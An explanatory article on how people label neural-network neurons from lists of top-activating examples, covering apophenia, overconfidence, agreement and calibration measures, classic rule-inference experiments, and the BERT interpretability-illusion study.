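# Apophenia and overconfidence when people label neurons from lists of examples

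## How a neuron gets a label, and three ways the label can mislead

A neural network is a large arithmetic program whose numerical settings come from training on data. Nobody decides in advance what the numbers inside it will stand for, so interpretability researchers try to find out afterwards. One of the most common methods is to take a single element of the network, such as a neuron, look up the few inputs that drive its value highest, and describe in a few words what those inputs share. Researchers then tend to use the description as a name, such as the "curve neuron" or the "boat neuron".

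People are very good at finding similarities, including ones that aren't there. Psychologists call this tendency apophenia, and they call people overconfident when they are surer than their rate of right answers warrants. Researchers have tested how much each of these affects the labels people give to neurons, with mixed results.

### Units, activations and top examples

In the simplest kind of network, a neuron multiplies each number from the previous layer by a weight fixed in training, then adds up the products. Feucht and Bau (2024), in *Neuron Interpretation*, work through a toy case where the incoming numbers are 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6, the weights are 0.34, −0.02 and 1.01, and the sum is 0.068 − 0.008 + 0.606 = 0.666. A last step turns any negative sum into zero. This neuron therefore outputs 0.666, while another neuron with weights −3.33, −4.50 and −0.92 outputs zero on the same input.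 The output is the neuron's activation, and an input that produces a high activation is said to excite the neuron.

In image networks, the same small filter sweeps across the whole picture and produces a map of values, one per position. Some researchers call the filter a neuron and others call it a channel. Researchers also study directions: they take a weighted sum of many neurons' activations, using weights they choose, and treat the total as if it were one neuron's output. (A single neuron is the direction with weight 1 on itself and 0 on everything else.) "Unit" is a convenient word for all of these. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, describes a growing shift away from single neurons towards the alternatives, but a direction also needs a label, and people can label it in the same way.

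To find a unit's top examples, a researcher needs a dataset. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) ran more than 600,000 sentences from four text collections through BERT, a language model from 2018, and kept the 768 numbers that its last layer gave for each sentence. They picked one of the 768, sorted the sentences of a collection by that number, and displayed the ten highest, which are the unit's top examples. For images, the entries are often smaller than a whole input. *DUNE* (2026), a method for separating the meanings of image units, ranks single locations within pictures, so one photograph can fill several places in the list. Other researchers compute an artificial input that drives the unit as high as possible, an approach that Feucht and Bau trace to work by Dumitru Erhan in 2009.

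Now suppose that Ana, a rater, opens the list for one unit of a language model. (The unit and the sentences are invented.) Three of the ten read:

- The ferry left the harbour an hour late.
- Two tugs dragged the tanker off the sandbank.
- He rowed back before the tide turned.

Four more involve boats. Of the remaining three, one is about rain and two come from tenancy agreements. Ana labels the neuron "boats" and moves on to the next one.

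Ana took perhaps a minute to write "boats", which is a reasonable label but a much broader claim than her list can support. It implies that sentences about boats in general excite the unit, and that sentences about other things in general do not. Ana has seen only sentences that excite the unit, and she has seen only ten of them. The smallest collection that Bolukbasi and colleagues used contains 58,645 sentences.

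### Three different errors

Ana's label could be wrong because there was no pattern for her to find. Bolukbasi and colleagues define a pattern as a property that a set of sentences shares, which can be structural (all the sentences are the same length) or lexical (all contain some variant of "coat of arms"). This definition is so broad that ten sentences about anything will often share something. Ana may have stretched a loose resemblance, or the sentences may really share a property for reasons unrelated to the unit. For example, if a third of the collection came from sea stories, ten sentences picked at random would contain three or four boats on average. Strictly speaking, only the stretched resemblance is apophenia, but both errors damage the label equally.

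A random control would expose it. Someone draws sets of ten sentences at random, mixes them in with the real lists, and has Ana judge them all without knowing which is which. If she finds patterns in the random sets that are as good and as frequent as those in the real lists, then finding one in a real list is no evidence about the unit. Bolukbasi and colleagues ran this control, and their raters saw patterns in some of the random sets, though far less often than in the top examples.

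The German psychiatrist Klaus Conrad coined the word apophenia in a 1958 monograph on the beginnings of schizophrenia. He used it for a stage of psychosis in which, according to *Do delusions have and give meaning?*, the patient experiences a delusional meaning as a revelation. Psychologists have since widened the term to cover a tendency in the general population, which *The neuromodulator of exploration* defines as perceiving "meaningful patterns and causal connections where none in fact exist".

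Suppose instead that the pattern is real and boats do excite the unit. Ana can still be too sure of what she knows. Perhaps only moving boats excite it, or only boats in fiction, and the label leaves that out. This kind of overconfidence shows up only when she has to predict something. In a two-choice prediction task, Ana sees the top examples, then two new sentences, and picks the one that she thinks excites the unit more. Guessing scores 50%. If she also states how sure she is, and the answers she is 90% sure of are right 65% of the time, she is overconfident. Overconfidence is the amount by which her stated confidence exceeds her accuracy, so a rater who scores 55% with a nearly useless label is not overconfident if she expected to score 55%.

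Ana treated the two tenancy agreements as noise, but they may not have been. Many units are polysemantic, meaning that several unrelated kinds of input excite them. If legal prose about renting excites this unit as strongly as boats do, then "boats" is false as a description of the whole unit, because it covers only one facet. An input that excites the unit strongly but doesn't fit the label would reveal this, and the places to look for one are further down the ranking and in other datasets. *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM* (2025) automates this kind of search. It samples inputs from several high levels of activation instead of only the very top, clusters them by similarity of meaning, and gives each cluster its own description.

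(Definitions of polysemanticity differ in strictness. *Understanding AI from the Inside* requires two distinct concepts that each produce a large activation, and also that tampering with those activations changes the model's behaviour with respect to both. A list of examples, however long, can only ever establish the part about large activations.)

These errors are easy to confuse because a test for one can miss another. If Ana has named only one of a unit's two facets, she will pass the random control, since the boats are in her list because the unit responds to them. She may also pass the prediction task with well-judged confidence, provided that the sentence that activates the unit more in each pair always comes from the boat side. Adding tenancy agreements to the pairs lowers her score, just as overconfidence in a bad label would, so a low score alone doesn't show which error caused it.

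*Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (Leavitt and Morcos, 2020), a position paper by two researchers at Facebook, was an early demand that claims about single units be open to refutation. It warned that judging by eye can serve as a "Rorschach test", in which people report what they bring to the inkblots. It also objected that showing the inputs that activate a unit most strongly encourages assumptions that few people check, above all that those inputs are representative of how the unit behaves.

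They proposed making hypotheses specific enough to be proven false, and gave examples ranging from weak to strong. The weakest is the claim that neurons selective for some feature are the "foundation" of what a network does, which nobody could refute because nobody can say what would be different if it were false. A somewhat better claim is that such neurons exist. This could be false, but finding such neurons means little unless someone has worked out how many to expect by chance. The strongest claim is that removing the neurons selective for curves should reduce the network's accuracy on round objects, in proportion to how selective the neurons were. It comes with a rival prediction for the case where the network relies on directions spread over many neurons. The label "boats" on a list of ten sentences is close to the weakest kind of claim, and it becomes stronger once someone commits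 to which new sentences should activate the neuron and which should not.

Leavitt and Morcos also point out that a label like Ana's, even if it correctly describes what activates a neuron, doesn't show what the network uses that neuron for. They cite an experiment by Donnelly and Roegiest in which removing a well-known "sentiment neuron" from a language model barely affected the model's ability to detect sentiment. They also complain that many studies of methods for explaining networks to people include no controlled experiments on people.

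### Measuring agreement

If a pattern is really in the list, two raters working separately should both tend to find it. But counting how often they agree is not enough, because two people with similar habits will agree fairly often by luck. The standard correction is a coefficient called kappa:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement, the share of cases in which the two gave the same answer, and $p_e$ is the agreement expected if each had answered at random but kept their own overall rate of yes and no. The top of the fraction is the agreement beyond chance, and the bottom is the most that could have been. A value of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no better than chance, and a negative value means worse than chance.

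*Measuring Agreement in Diagnostics* (Vanbelle, Hernandez Engelhart and Blix, 2025) gives an example in which two obstetricians classify the same 20 recordings of a baby's heart rate before birth as normal or abnormal. One calls 30% abnormal and the other 45%, and they agree on 17 of the 20, so $p_o$ is 0.85. They would both say "abnormal" by chance in 0.30 × 0.45 = 0.135 of cases and both say "normal" in 0.70 × 0.55 = 0.385, so $p_e$ is 0.52. Kappa is then (0.85 − 0.52) / (1 − 0.52), or 0.69.

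The correction matters more for people labelling units, because they may say yes nearly all the time. Suppose Ana and a second rater, Ben, each look at 100 lists, answer only whether there is a pattern, and say yes to 90. By chance alone, they would agree on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82 of the lists. So if they agree on 82 of the 100, kappa is zero, even though 82% agreement sounds high.

Kappa also depends on how chance agreement is defined. Vanbelle and colleagues describe a version that treats chance as each rater tossing a fair coin, so $p_e$ is always 0.5. This barely changes kappa for the obstetricians (0.70 instead of 0.69), but raises it from zero to 0.64 for Ana and Ben.

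Free-form labels make agreement harder to measure, because somebody has to decide whether "boats" and "things at sea" count as the same answer. A rater who suspects a polysemantic unit may also want to give two answers, which the basic formula can't handle. *Measuring agreement among several raters* extends the formula to raters who choose more than one category. Even so, raters can agree and be wrong. Ana and Ben can both be misled by a random set that happens to contain four boats, and they can both overlook the tenancy agreements.

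### Measuring confidence

Say Ana does 100 pairs of the two-choice task and gives a probability that each answer is right. She says she is 90% sure on 50 pairs and gets 35 of them (70%) right. She says she is 60% sure on the other 50 and gets 25 (50%) right.

Calibration is how closely a person's stated confidence matches how often they are right. A well-calibrated person is right on 80% of the answers they give with 80% confidence. Ana is overconfident at both of her confidence levels. Over the whole test, her confidence averages 75%, but she gets 60% of the answers right. Resolution is whether confidence is higher on right answers than on wrong ones. Ana shows some resolution, since her confidence averages 77.5% on the answers she got right and about 71% on those she got wrong.

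Fleming and Lau (2014), in *How to measure metacognition*, set out how the two fit into a single score, the Brier score. It is the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, counting a right answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0, so lower is better. It splits into three parts:

$$\text{Brier score} = \bar{c}(1-\bar{c}) + \frac{1}{N}\sum_j N_j (f_j - \bar{c}_j)^2 - \frac{1}{N}\sum_j N_j (\bar{c}_j - \bar{c})^2$$

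The sums run over the confidence levels a person used. $N_j$ is the number of answers at a level, $f_j$ the stated probability, $\bar{c}_j$ the share right at that level, $N$ the total number of answers and $\bar{c}$ the share right overall. The first term depends only on $\bar{c}$. The second is the calibration error, and the third, which is subtracted, is resolution. For Ana the sum is 0.24 + 0.025 − 0.01 = 0.255. A rater who says 50% for every pair gets 0.25. Ana does know something about the unit, but she scores slightly worse than that rater because her overconfidence adds more to the total than her resolution subtracts.

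Either quality can occur without the other. Fleming and Lau imagine a quiz-taker who gives 90% confidence to every answer she gets right, 80% to every answer she gets wrong, and is right 60% of the time. Her confidence separates right from wrong perfectly, but it averages 86%, far above her score of 60%. In *Metacognition and metacognitive monitoring in aging*, Pournaghdali, Cheng and colleagues (2026) describe the reverse case, a person who expects to get 75% right and does, but is mistaken about which answers those were.

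If raters state their confidence in three verbal steps, say "not confident", "fairly confident" and "very confident", instead of percentages, we can still measure resolution but not calibration. Resolution needs only an order. If Ana's "very confident" answers are right 70% of the time and her "not confident" ones 50%, her confidence is tracking something. But we can't say whether 70% is too low for "very confident", because she never gave a number. Fleming and Lau make the same point about numbered scales. A confidence rating of "4" means little outside its experiment, whereas a stated probability of 0.7 can be compared with the actual rate of right answers. People also use such words differently. *Reverse engineering of metacognition* quotes an old observation that some people are "nearly always quite or fairly confident" and others seldom are, so a difference between two raters on a verbal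 scale may be a difference in vocabulary. If raters chose "very confident" for every pair and got 50% right, that would suggest overconfidence however they used the words, but the scale still couldn't show how large it was.

Resolution also has a limitation, because it depends on how well the person does the task. Fleming and Lau point out that when someone performs entirely at chance, their right answers are lucky guesses, and they couldn't tell them apart from the wrong ones however well they knew themselves. So if Ana can't predict a unit, her low resolution on it isn't separate evidence of poor judgment.

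## Number triples and small samples: how people infer a rule from a few examples

When Ana reads ten sentences and writes the label "boats", she infers a rule from a few cases that fit it. Psychologists studied this kind of inference decades before anyone labelled neurons, and their experiments help explain why a short list can feel conclusive.

### The 2-4-6 task

Wason (1960), in *On the failure to eliminate hypotheses in a conceptual task*, told 29 psychology undergraduates that the numbers 2, 4, 6 obeyed a simple rule, and asked them to discover it. Each student wrote down further sets of three numbers, with a reason for choosing each set, and Wason told them only whether the set obeyed the rule. They were to announce a rule only when they felt "highly confident" of it. The rule was that the three numbers had to be in increasing order.

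Six students got the rule right at their first announcement, twenty-two announced a wrong rule, and one never announced a rule. The most common wrong answer by far was that the numbers go up in twos. Others were consecutive even numbers, multiples of the first number (as in 7, 14, 21), and equal steps of any size. All of these are narrower than the real rule, since any triple that fits one of them is also in increasing order.

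That makes the wrong rules hard to reject. A student who believes the rule is "up in twos" and tries 16, 18, 20 gets a yes, and could keep getting yeses with similar triples. Trying 6, 4, 2 doesn't help either, because the answer is no under both "up in twos" and "increasing". The student has to try a triple like 1, 17, 23, which breaks "up in twos" but still gets a yes.

Of the 22 students who announced a wrong rule, 15 never tried a triple that conflicted with a reason they had already given. On average, the 22 announced a rule after 3.7 triples, while the six who were right tried eight. For 18 of the 22, the reason they gave for their first triple reappeared as at least part of the rule they announced.

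One 19-year-old tried 1, 3, 5, then 16, 18, 20, then 99, 101, 103, and announced that the rule was adding two, because the numbers "can hardly have any other connection". Told that this was wrong, she proposed that the middle number is the average of the outer two. She then proposed that the third number is the second plus the gap between the first two, which is the averaging rule in different words. She gave up after 45 minutes. Two other students also announced a rule of their own again in different words, which reminded Wason of people who blame a failed spell on its pronunciation.

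Wason considered some more charitable explanations for the wrong answers. The students might have announced a rule just to end the session, but they seemed well motivated and were surprised to be wrong. They might also have taken the task for a school number puzzle with only one possible answer. Some of the results fit this second explanation. Thirteen students announced exactly one wrong rule, and after being told it was wrong, ten of them got it right on their next attempt (the other three made no further announcement). Another nine students announced at least two wrong rules.

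The students had to feel highly confident before announcing a rule, so the 22 wrong first announcements look like overconfidence. But Wason didn't ask them for probabilities, so we can't measure the gap between their confidence and their accuracy.

Ana is worse off than the students in one respect, because they could test any triple they liked and she has only a list of sentences that excite the unit. If the unit responds to vehicles of every kind and her ten sentences happen to be about boats, all ten fit the label "boats". She would have to test a sentence about another vehicle, such as a tractor, to find out that the label is too narrow.

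### Trusting a small sample

Training in statistics doesn't reliably protect people from reading too much into a few cases. In *Belief in the law of small numbers*, a reprint of their 1971 paper, Tversky and Kahneman (1982) asked people at meetings of the Mathematical Psychology Group and the American Psychological Association to imagine they had confirmed a theory with an experiment on 20 people (z = 2.23, significant at the usual 5% level) and were about to run 10 more. They then asked how likely it was that those 10, analysed separately, would also give a significant result on the more lenient one-tailed test.

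The median answer was 85%. The real figure is below one half, which takes only a short calculation to show. For an effect of a given size, z grows with the square root of the number of people. If the true effect is exactly as large as the first experiment suggested, the expected z for the new group is

$$2.23 \times \sqrt{10/20} \approx 1.58$$

The one-tailed test requires a z of 1.645, so the new result will fall slightly below the threshold on average and has about a 47% chance of reaching it. That chance is even lower if luck inflated the first result.

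The law of large numbers is a theorem about large random samples, which tend to resemble the population they come from. The respondents answered as if a sample of ten people had to resemble it too. The paper's title refers to this mistake. Benjamin, Moore and Rabin, who later ran experiments on the same bias with paid participants, call the name sardonic.

### Striking evidence and plentiful evidence

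People don't overrate every sample, however. In work published in 1992, Dale Griffin and Amos Tversky proposed that confidence depends much more on how extreme the evidence is (its strength) than on how much of it there is (its weight). The figures below come from an earlier manuscript of that work in *Decision Under Conflict*, a report to the US Air Force (Tversky, 1990).

They asked 16 Stanford students to imagine a coin that, when spun, lands on one side three times out of five. The students didn't know which side. They saw 12 sets of results, each with more heads than tails, and for each one gave the probability that the coin favoured heads. The student who came closest to the correct values would win $20.

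The correct values are easy to work out. Each head multiplies the odds in favour of heads by 0.6/0.4 = 1.5, and each tail divides them by 1.5. With $h$ heads and $t$ tails, the odds are

$$\frac{P(\text{favours heads})}{P(\text{favours tails})} = 1.5^{\,h-t}$$

Only the lead of heads over tails matters. Three heads and no tails are exactly as good as ten heads and seven tails, because both give odds of 3.375 to 1, or 77%. The students didn't see it that way:

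| Heads and tails | Spins | Correct probability | Median answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 and 0 | 3 | 77% | 85% |
| 4 and 1 | 5 | 77% | 80% |
| 6 and 3 | 9 | 77% | 67% |
| 10 and 7 | 17 | 77% | 59.5% |
| 5 and 0 | 5 | 88% | 92.5% |
| 7 and 2 | 9 | 88% | 77% |
| 11 and 6 | 17 | 88% | 64.5% |
| 19 and 14 | 33 | 88% | 60% |

In a statistical fit to the answers, the proportion of heads counted for nearly six times as much as the number of spins, though the two should have counted equally.

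A list of ten top examples with a clear theme is striking and short, so this result suggests that Ana will be overconfident. But the students in the coin experiment were only slightly overconfident (by 8 points after three heads and 4.5 after five), and their larger errors came from being underconfident. After 33 spins, they were 28 points less sure than they should have been.

Another experiment in the manuscript is even more relevant to labels. Fifty students judged which of two types of foreign coin had produced a set of 12 spins. The first type landed heads 60% of the time in both versions of the task. The second landed heads 50% of the time in the hard version and 25% in the easy one, where the types were much easier to tell apart. When seven of the 12 spins were heads, the correct probability for the first type was 54% in the hard version and 95% in the easy one. The students' median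 answers were 55% and 65%. They mostly judged how well the results fitted the first type and took little account of how well they fitted the second.

Ana can do the same with her label. "Boats" fits seven of her ten sentences. That feels like support, but its strength depends on how well another label would fit the same sentences.

### The size principle

There is also a respectable argument for trusting a short list. Suppose somebody draws examples at random from a concept and you have to guess which concept it is. If two candidates both cover every example, you should favour the narrower one, because the broader one could have produced so many other examples and didn't. Psychologists who model learning as probabilistic inference call this the size principle. For a candidate concept $h$ that contains $|h|$ possible examples, the probability of drawing a particular series of $n$ examples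 is

$$p(x_1, \ldots, x_n \mid h) = \frac{1}{|h|^n}$$

provided that $h$ contains them all. If it doesn't, the probability is zero.

In a hypothetical collection of a million sentences, 1% are about boats and 5% are about vehicles, boats included. A given boat sentence has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being drawn if the concept is "boats", and a 1 in 50,000 chance if it is "vehicles". One boat sentence therefore favours "boats" by 5 to 1, and three drawn at random favour it by 5 × 5 × 5 = 125 to 1. Somebody who began by thinking "vehicles" ten times as likely should now think "boats" 12.5 times as likely. After ten boat sentences, the factor is 5 to the tenth power, or almost ten million.

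Wason's students look more sensible in this light. Among whole numbers from 1 to 100, 161,700 triples are increasing, and only 96 of those go up in twos. If 2, 4, 6 had been drawn at random, it would have favoured "up in twos" over "increasing" by nearly 1,700 to 1. But Wason didn't draw it at random. He designed the task so that students would meet plausible narrow rules first.

The triples that the students then made up did not help them choose between "up in twos" and "increasing". When a student asks whether 16, 18, 20 fits, the answer is certain to be yes under either rule, so the likelihood ratio is 1. After three such answers it is still 1 × 1 × 1 = 1. If the same triples had been drawn at random from those that fit the rule, they would have been overwhelming evidence for "up in twos".

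How closely people follow the size principle is still uncertain. In *Evidence for the size principle in semantic and perceptual domains*, Peterson (2017) calls the case for treating it as a law of human thought "far from conclusive". The coin experiment gives a reason for doubt. Under the size principle, certainty should grow very fast with the number of examples, but the students in that experiment gave the number too little weight.

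### Why top examples don't earn the factor

A unit's top examples are the inputs that excite it most, rather than a random sample of all the inputs that excite it, so they can make a broad unit look narrow.

Imagine a unit that responds to all vehicles, but somewhat more to boats. (The numbers are invented.) In the same million sentences, its activations form a bell curve around 5 for the 40,000 sentences about other vehicles and around 6 for the 10,000 boat sentences, both with a standard deviation of 1. The curves overlap so much that if Ana picked one sentence from each group at random, the one about the other vehicle would have the higher activation about 24% of the time.

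The top ten barely reflect this overlap. Far out in the tail, a small difference in averages produces a large difference in counts. Boats make up only a fifth of the vehicle sentences, but about nine of the top ten would be boats, and all ten would be boats more than 40% of the time. A unit that responds only to boats would produce ten boats every time. Seeing ten boats therefore favours "only boats" over "vehicles, but boats a bit more" by a little over 2 to 1. Someone who treated the list as ten random draws would put the ratio at almost ten million to one, and would be far too sure of a label that is too narrow.

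Ana can conclude from such a list that boats excite the unit more than other vehicles do. If the unit responded equally to all vehicles, a boat would fill each place on the list only one time in five, and ten boats in a row would be extremely unlikely. But she can't conclude that other vehicles don't excite the unit at all.

The calculation also assumes independent draws, but top examples often aren't independent. DUNE's lists can contain three entries from the same photograph, which should count as closer to one example than to three.

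A researcher could restore most of the argument by drawing the ten sentences at random from everything above a modest level of activation. The list would then be a fair sample of what activates the unit at that level or higher. In the invented example, about two of the ten would be boats, and Ana would probably write "vehicles". PRISM partly takes this approach by sampling from several high levels of activation.

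### How far this carries over to neurons

None of these participants labelled neurons. Wason's students did a single task with a misleading first example, and the coin problems had exact answers that anyone with the formula could calculate. The experiments make it plausible that Ana will be too confident in a label that is too narrow, but only experiments with real units can show whether this happens, and how strongly.

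Inferring a rule from a few examples also often works well in ordinary life. A parent teaching a child the word "dog" points at whichever dogs happen to walk past, which is close to random sampling. The child is therefore right to ignore the possibility that "dog" means any animal. The habit becomes a problem when somebody has selected the examples for being extreme and the reader treats them as typical.

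Overconfidence also varies with the task. In Tversky and Griffin's manuscript, 111 students predicted public events, such as football results and television ratings, with 77% confidence and 62% accuracy. Another 60 predicted their own answers to a later opinion poll and were slightly underconfident, with 81% confidence and 87% accuracy. According to the manuscript, overconfidence shrinks greatly or vanishes when people estimate how many answers they got right overall instead of rating each answer separately. *Decision Under Conflict* (Tversky, 1992), the final report on the same grant, attributes this to people judging each answer by the balance of arguments for and against it, with too little regard for how much evidence supports those arguments.

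The manuscript also names weather forecasters as an exception to the general pattern. They give realistic probabilities of rain, and they find out almost immediately whether they were right. Someone who labels units from top examples usually doesn't get this feedback unless a researcher asks them to predict how the unit will respond to new inputs.

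## BERT: patterns found in top sentences, random directions and random sets

Most people who label neurons never learn how often they would find a pattern in random sentences. Bolukbasi and colleagues measured their own rate by mixing lists of random sentences with lists of BERT's top examples and judging them all without knowing which were which.

### How they built the lists

The four collections hold 624,712 sentences: 164,246 questions from the website Quora, 58,645 sentences from Wikipedia passages in a question-answering dataset, 203,736 from a random sample of Wikipedia, and 198,085 from online novels. BERT puts a special marker in front of each sentence and computes 768 numbers for this marker as a summary of the whole sentence. Each of these numbers counts as a "neuron" here.

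Every list had ten sentences from a single collection, which the researchers chose in one of three ways:

- the ten with the highest value for a randomly chosen neuron;
- the ten with the highest value for a random direction, with random weights on all 768 numbers;
- ten sentences at random.

The researchers rated the lists themselves, with two of the six raters judging each list. They knew which collection the sentences came from, but not whether the sentences were top examples or a random draw. They noted whether they saw a pattern and which sentences fitted it. A pattern had to fit at least three of the ten sentences.

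The random sets are a control that shows how often raters report a pattern in sentences chosen at random, while the random directions provide a comparison for the neurons. BERT still determines which sentences rank highest for a random direction, so the pattern in such a list can be real, but there is no particular reason for an arbitrary combination of 768 numbers to represent a concept. If lists from random directions look as meaningful as lists from neurons, a meaningful-looking list is poor evidence that a neuron represents a concept.

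### Neuron 221

The paper's main example is neuron 221. Its top sentences from Quora included questions about the meaning of Eric Clapton's "Angel", Johnny Cash's "King of the Hill" and "Mad World" by Tears for Fears. Anyone who looked only at these sentences would have labelled the neuron "song titles", or perhaps "questions about what a song means".

In the question-answering collection, the top sentences were about a football club's talks over a new stadium in June 2006, a pilot who rammed a German bomber on 15 September 1940, and a newsletter from the manager of the band Queen in August 2010. All three begin with a date, so the label would now be "historical events" or "sentences that start with a date". In the top sentences from the novels, one character pulls a document out of a briefcase, another takes a business card from a pocket, and a third takes a walkie-talkie out of his coat.

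A determined reader can still find a pattern in these nine sentences, since each contains the name of a person, band or club. Names might even be what excites the neuron. But many sentences contain names, and a rater who looks for something that nine sentences share will usually find it. To test the idea, someone would have to check whether sentences with names excite neuron 221 more than sentences without them.

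Bolukbasi and colleagues report that this neuron is not unusual. They compared lists across the four collections, merged patterns that meant the same thing, and counted an average of 2.5 distinct patterns per neuron.

### What the raters found

| Lists | Number | Both raters found a pattern | Neither did | Raters split | Sentences fitting a pattern (average) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons | 25 | 20 (80%) | 3 (12%) | 2 (8%) | 6.80 |
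| Random directions | 33 | 27 (82%) | 0 | 6 (18%) | 6.89 |
| Random sets | 29 | 4 (14%) | 14 (48%) | 11 (38%) | 5.05 |

Both raters found a pattern almost six times as often in a neuron's list as in a random set, and the patterns in the neurons' lists covered more sentences. Apophenia alone would have produced about the same rate in each, so the comparison mostly supports the raters' judgments.

Later accounts repeat the 14% figure for random sets. One is *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a review of how networks represent more concepts than they have neurons. The 14% counts only sets in which both raters saw a pattern. At least one rater saw a pattern in 15 of the 29 random sets, just over half.

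People who label neurons often work alone, so single judgements matter too. Raters said yes in 19 of 58 judgements of random sets (33%), 42 of 50 for neurons (84%) and 60 of 66 for random directions (91%). A yes from one rater is therefore about 2.6 times as common for a neuron's list as for a random set. A yes from both raters is 5.8 times as common, so it is much better evidence that the list isn't random.

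At least one rater saw a pattern in 12 of the 18 random sets from the two Wikipedia collections, 3 of the 6 from novels, and none of the 5 from Quora.

Raters, however, found patterns as often in the lists for random directions as in those for neurons, and the patterns covered equally many sentences. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* concludes that in this setting a convincing description can't be used to distinguish a neuron from a random direction. Eight years earlier, *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013) had reported something similar in image networks. It compared the images that most excite single units with those that most excite random directions, first in a network that recognizes handwritten digits. The images for a random direction resembled one another as much as those for a single unit, though this was a judgement from looking at the images, not a count by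 blind raters.

### Why the agreement score collapses

Agreement beyond chance is harder to read from the table than it looks. The paper doesn't report which of the two raters said yes to a split list, so we have to assume that both had the same overall rate of yes. For neurons, that rate is 0.84. Two people who said yes at random 84% of the time would agree on 0.84² + 0.16² = 0.731 of the lists. The raters agreed on 23 of 25, or 0.92, which gives

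$$\kappa = \frac{0.92 - 0.731}{1 - 0.731} \approx 0.70$$

The same calculation gives −0.10 for random directions and 0.14 for random sets.

The negative kappa for random directions means that the raters agreed slightly less often than expected by chance. They agreed on 27 of the 33 lists (82%), but like Ana and Ben, they said yes so often that chance alone would have produced 83% agreement. A high kappa requires raters to agree on which lists have patterns and which don't, and hardly any of these lists lacked a pattern.

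Kappa is also very unstable with so few "no" answers. If both raters had said no to two of the six lists they disagreed on, it would have risen from −0.10 to 0.43. The kappa of 0.70 for neurons is just as unstable, because it depends on the three lists in which neither rater saw a pattern. If both raters had said yes to those three, they would still have agreed on 23 of 25 lists, but kappa would have been −0.04.

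The kappa score for random sets is more informative because the answers were more mixed. The raters agreed on 62% of these lists, compared with 56% expected by chance, so whether a random set seemed to have a pattern depended a good deal on the rater. But with only 29 lists, a rough 95% range for kappa is −0.26 to 0.54, so the raters may have agreed moderately well or not at all.

The six raters also differed in how readily they reported patterns. One reported 0.56 patterns per list, and another reported 1.6 (40 patterns in 25 lists). Bolukbasi and colleagues take this as a sign that some patterns came from a rater's "(overactive) imagination". But the raters didn't all judge the same lists, so part of the difference may be because some raters got more random sets and would have found fewer patterns.

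### How random sentences come to share something

A rater doesn't need much imagination to find a pattern in a random set. Suppose that 10% of the sentences in a collection have some property, such as mentioning a war. The probability that at least three of ten random sentences have it is

$$1 - \sum_{k=0}^{2} \binom{10}{k}\, 0.1^k \, 0.9^{10-k} = 1 - 0.349 - 0.387 - 0.194 \approx 0.07$$

That is fairly unlikely for any one property, but a rater will accept any shared property, not just wars. The patterns in the paper include geography, flirtation, Windows 8 and very long sentences. If a rater would notice any of 50 independent properties, each present in 10% of sentences, the probability that at least one turns up three times is 1 − 0.93⁵⁰, or 97%.

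The result depends heavily on how common the properties are. If each appears in only 5% of sentences, the probability for a single property falls to 1.15%, and the probability of at least one match among 50 falls to 44%. The result also depends on the properties being independent. Real properties overlap, since sentences about wars often contain dates, and this overlap makes a chance match less likely.

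The raters said yes to a third of the random sets, far below the 97% expected with 50 properties. We would expect a rate of one third from someone who had only five or six independent properties in mind, each present in 10% of sentences. The raters may have ignored weak matches, or they may have noticed far fewer than 50 properties.

The patterns in the top examples covered nearly seven sentences on average, too many for luck of this kind to explain. In the example with 50 properties at 10%, the best match would cover three or four sentences in about nine lists out of ten, and seven or more in roughly one list in 2,000.

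It also doesn't explain the patterns in the random sets very well, because they covered five sentences. Some of these patterns probably came from themes that run through a whole collection. If 40% of the sentences in a collection share a property, at least three of ten random sentences will have it 83% of the time. Bolukbasi and colleagues favour this explanation and refer to topic biases in their datasets. The other possibility is that raters found three sentences that fitted and then stretched the pattern to include two more, which would be apophenia in the strict sense. Deciding between these explanations would require a count of how many sentences in the whole collection fit each reported pattern, which the paper doesn't give.

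### Narrow collections and clusters of similar sentences

Bolukbasi and colleagues propose three causes. One is the raters' imagination, but it explains little about neuron 221, because the Quora questions really are about songs and the Wikipedia sentences really do begin with dates. The other two have to do with the text and with BERT.

One reason is that each collection covers a narrow slice of English. If we treat a sentence's 768 numbers as coordinates, each sentence is a point in a space, and the four collections occupy largely separate regions of it. The researchers trained a simple classifier on these numbers alone, and it could tell with high accuracy which collection a sentence came from. A neuron corresponds to one direction in this space. The Quora questions furthest in that direction are in a different region from the Wikipedia sentences furthest in it, so the two groups need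 not be about the same thing.

The paper describes the activations as similar across collections, but it reports that the ranges of the top ten overlapped in only 38% of comparisons between two collections. In the other 62%, every top sentence from one collection activated the neuron more than every top sentence from the other. If a researcher pooled such a pair of collections, the top ten would all come from one of them, and the researcher would miss the pattern in the other.

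Pooling many kinds of text may still help. Neo, Cohen and Barez (2024), in *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers*, took their top examples from the Pile, which combines code, books, academic writing and other sources. All 50 of the sets they tabulated drew on at least two of these sources, and most drew on three to five. They also chose neurons whose output favours a particular next word, which they expected to behave more consistently than neurons in general. They give both choices as reasons why their method may avoid the illusion, but they didn't test whether it does. They add that the problem could return if a neuron reaches its highest activations in only one kind of text.

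The remaining cause is that BERT places sentences with similar meanings close together. The ten sentences furthest out in any direction are often near one another, so they share a theme even if the direction has nothing to do with it. This would explain why random directions did as well as neurons.

To test it, the researchers compared the similarities among a list's sentences with the similarities between each sentence and its ten nearest neighbours in the whole collection. If a list is just a clump of neighbours, the two sets should overlap. The overlap, scored from 0 to 1, averaged 0.026 for lists with a pattern and 0.010 for lists without one (p = 0.0004). Both averages are small, so even the patterned lists were far from being pure clumps. When each collection was tested separately, the difference was significant at the 5% level for Quora and the novels but not for the two Wikipedia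 collections.

Some sentences are also top examples for many neurons. One Quora question, about a slang word in a Dr. Dre song, was in the top ten for 56 of the 768 neurons. The 768 Quora lists have 7,680 places, but only 4,551 different questions fill them, and the 1% of questions furthest from all the others take up 48% of the places. Several neurons had lists full of quoted titles and lyrics, like the one for neuron 221. A label such as "song titles" would fit all of those lists, so it tells us little about any one neuron. These unusual sentences don't fully explain the illusion, which persisted when the researchers left out the most distant 1% of questions, and again when they left out 10%.

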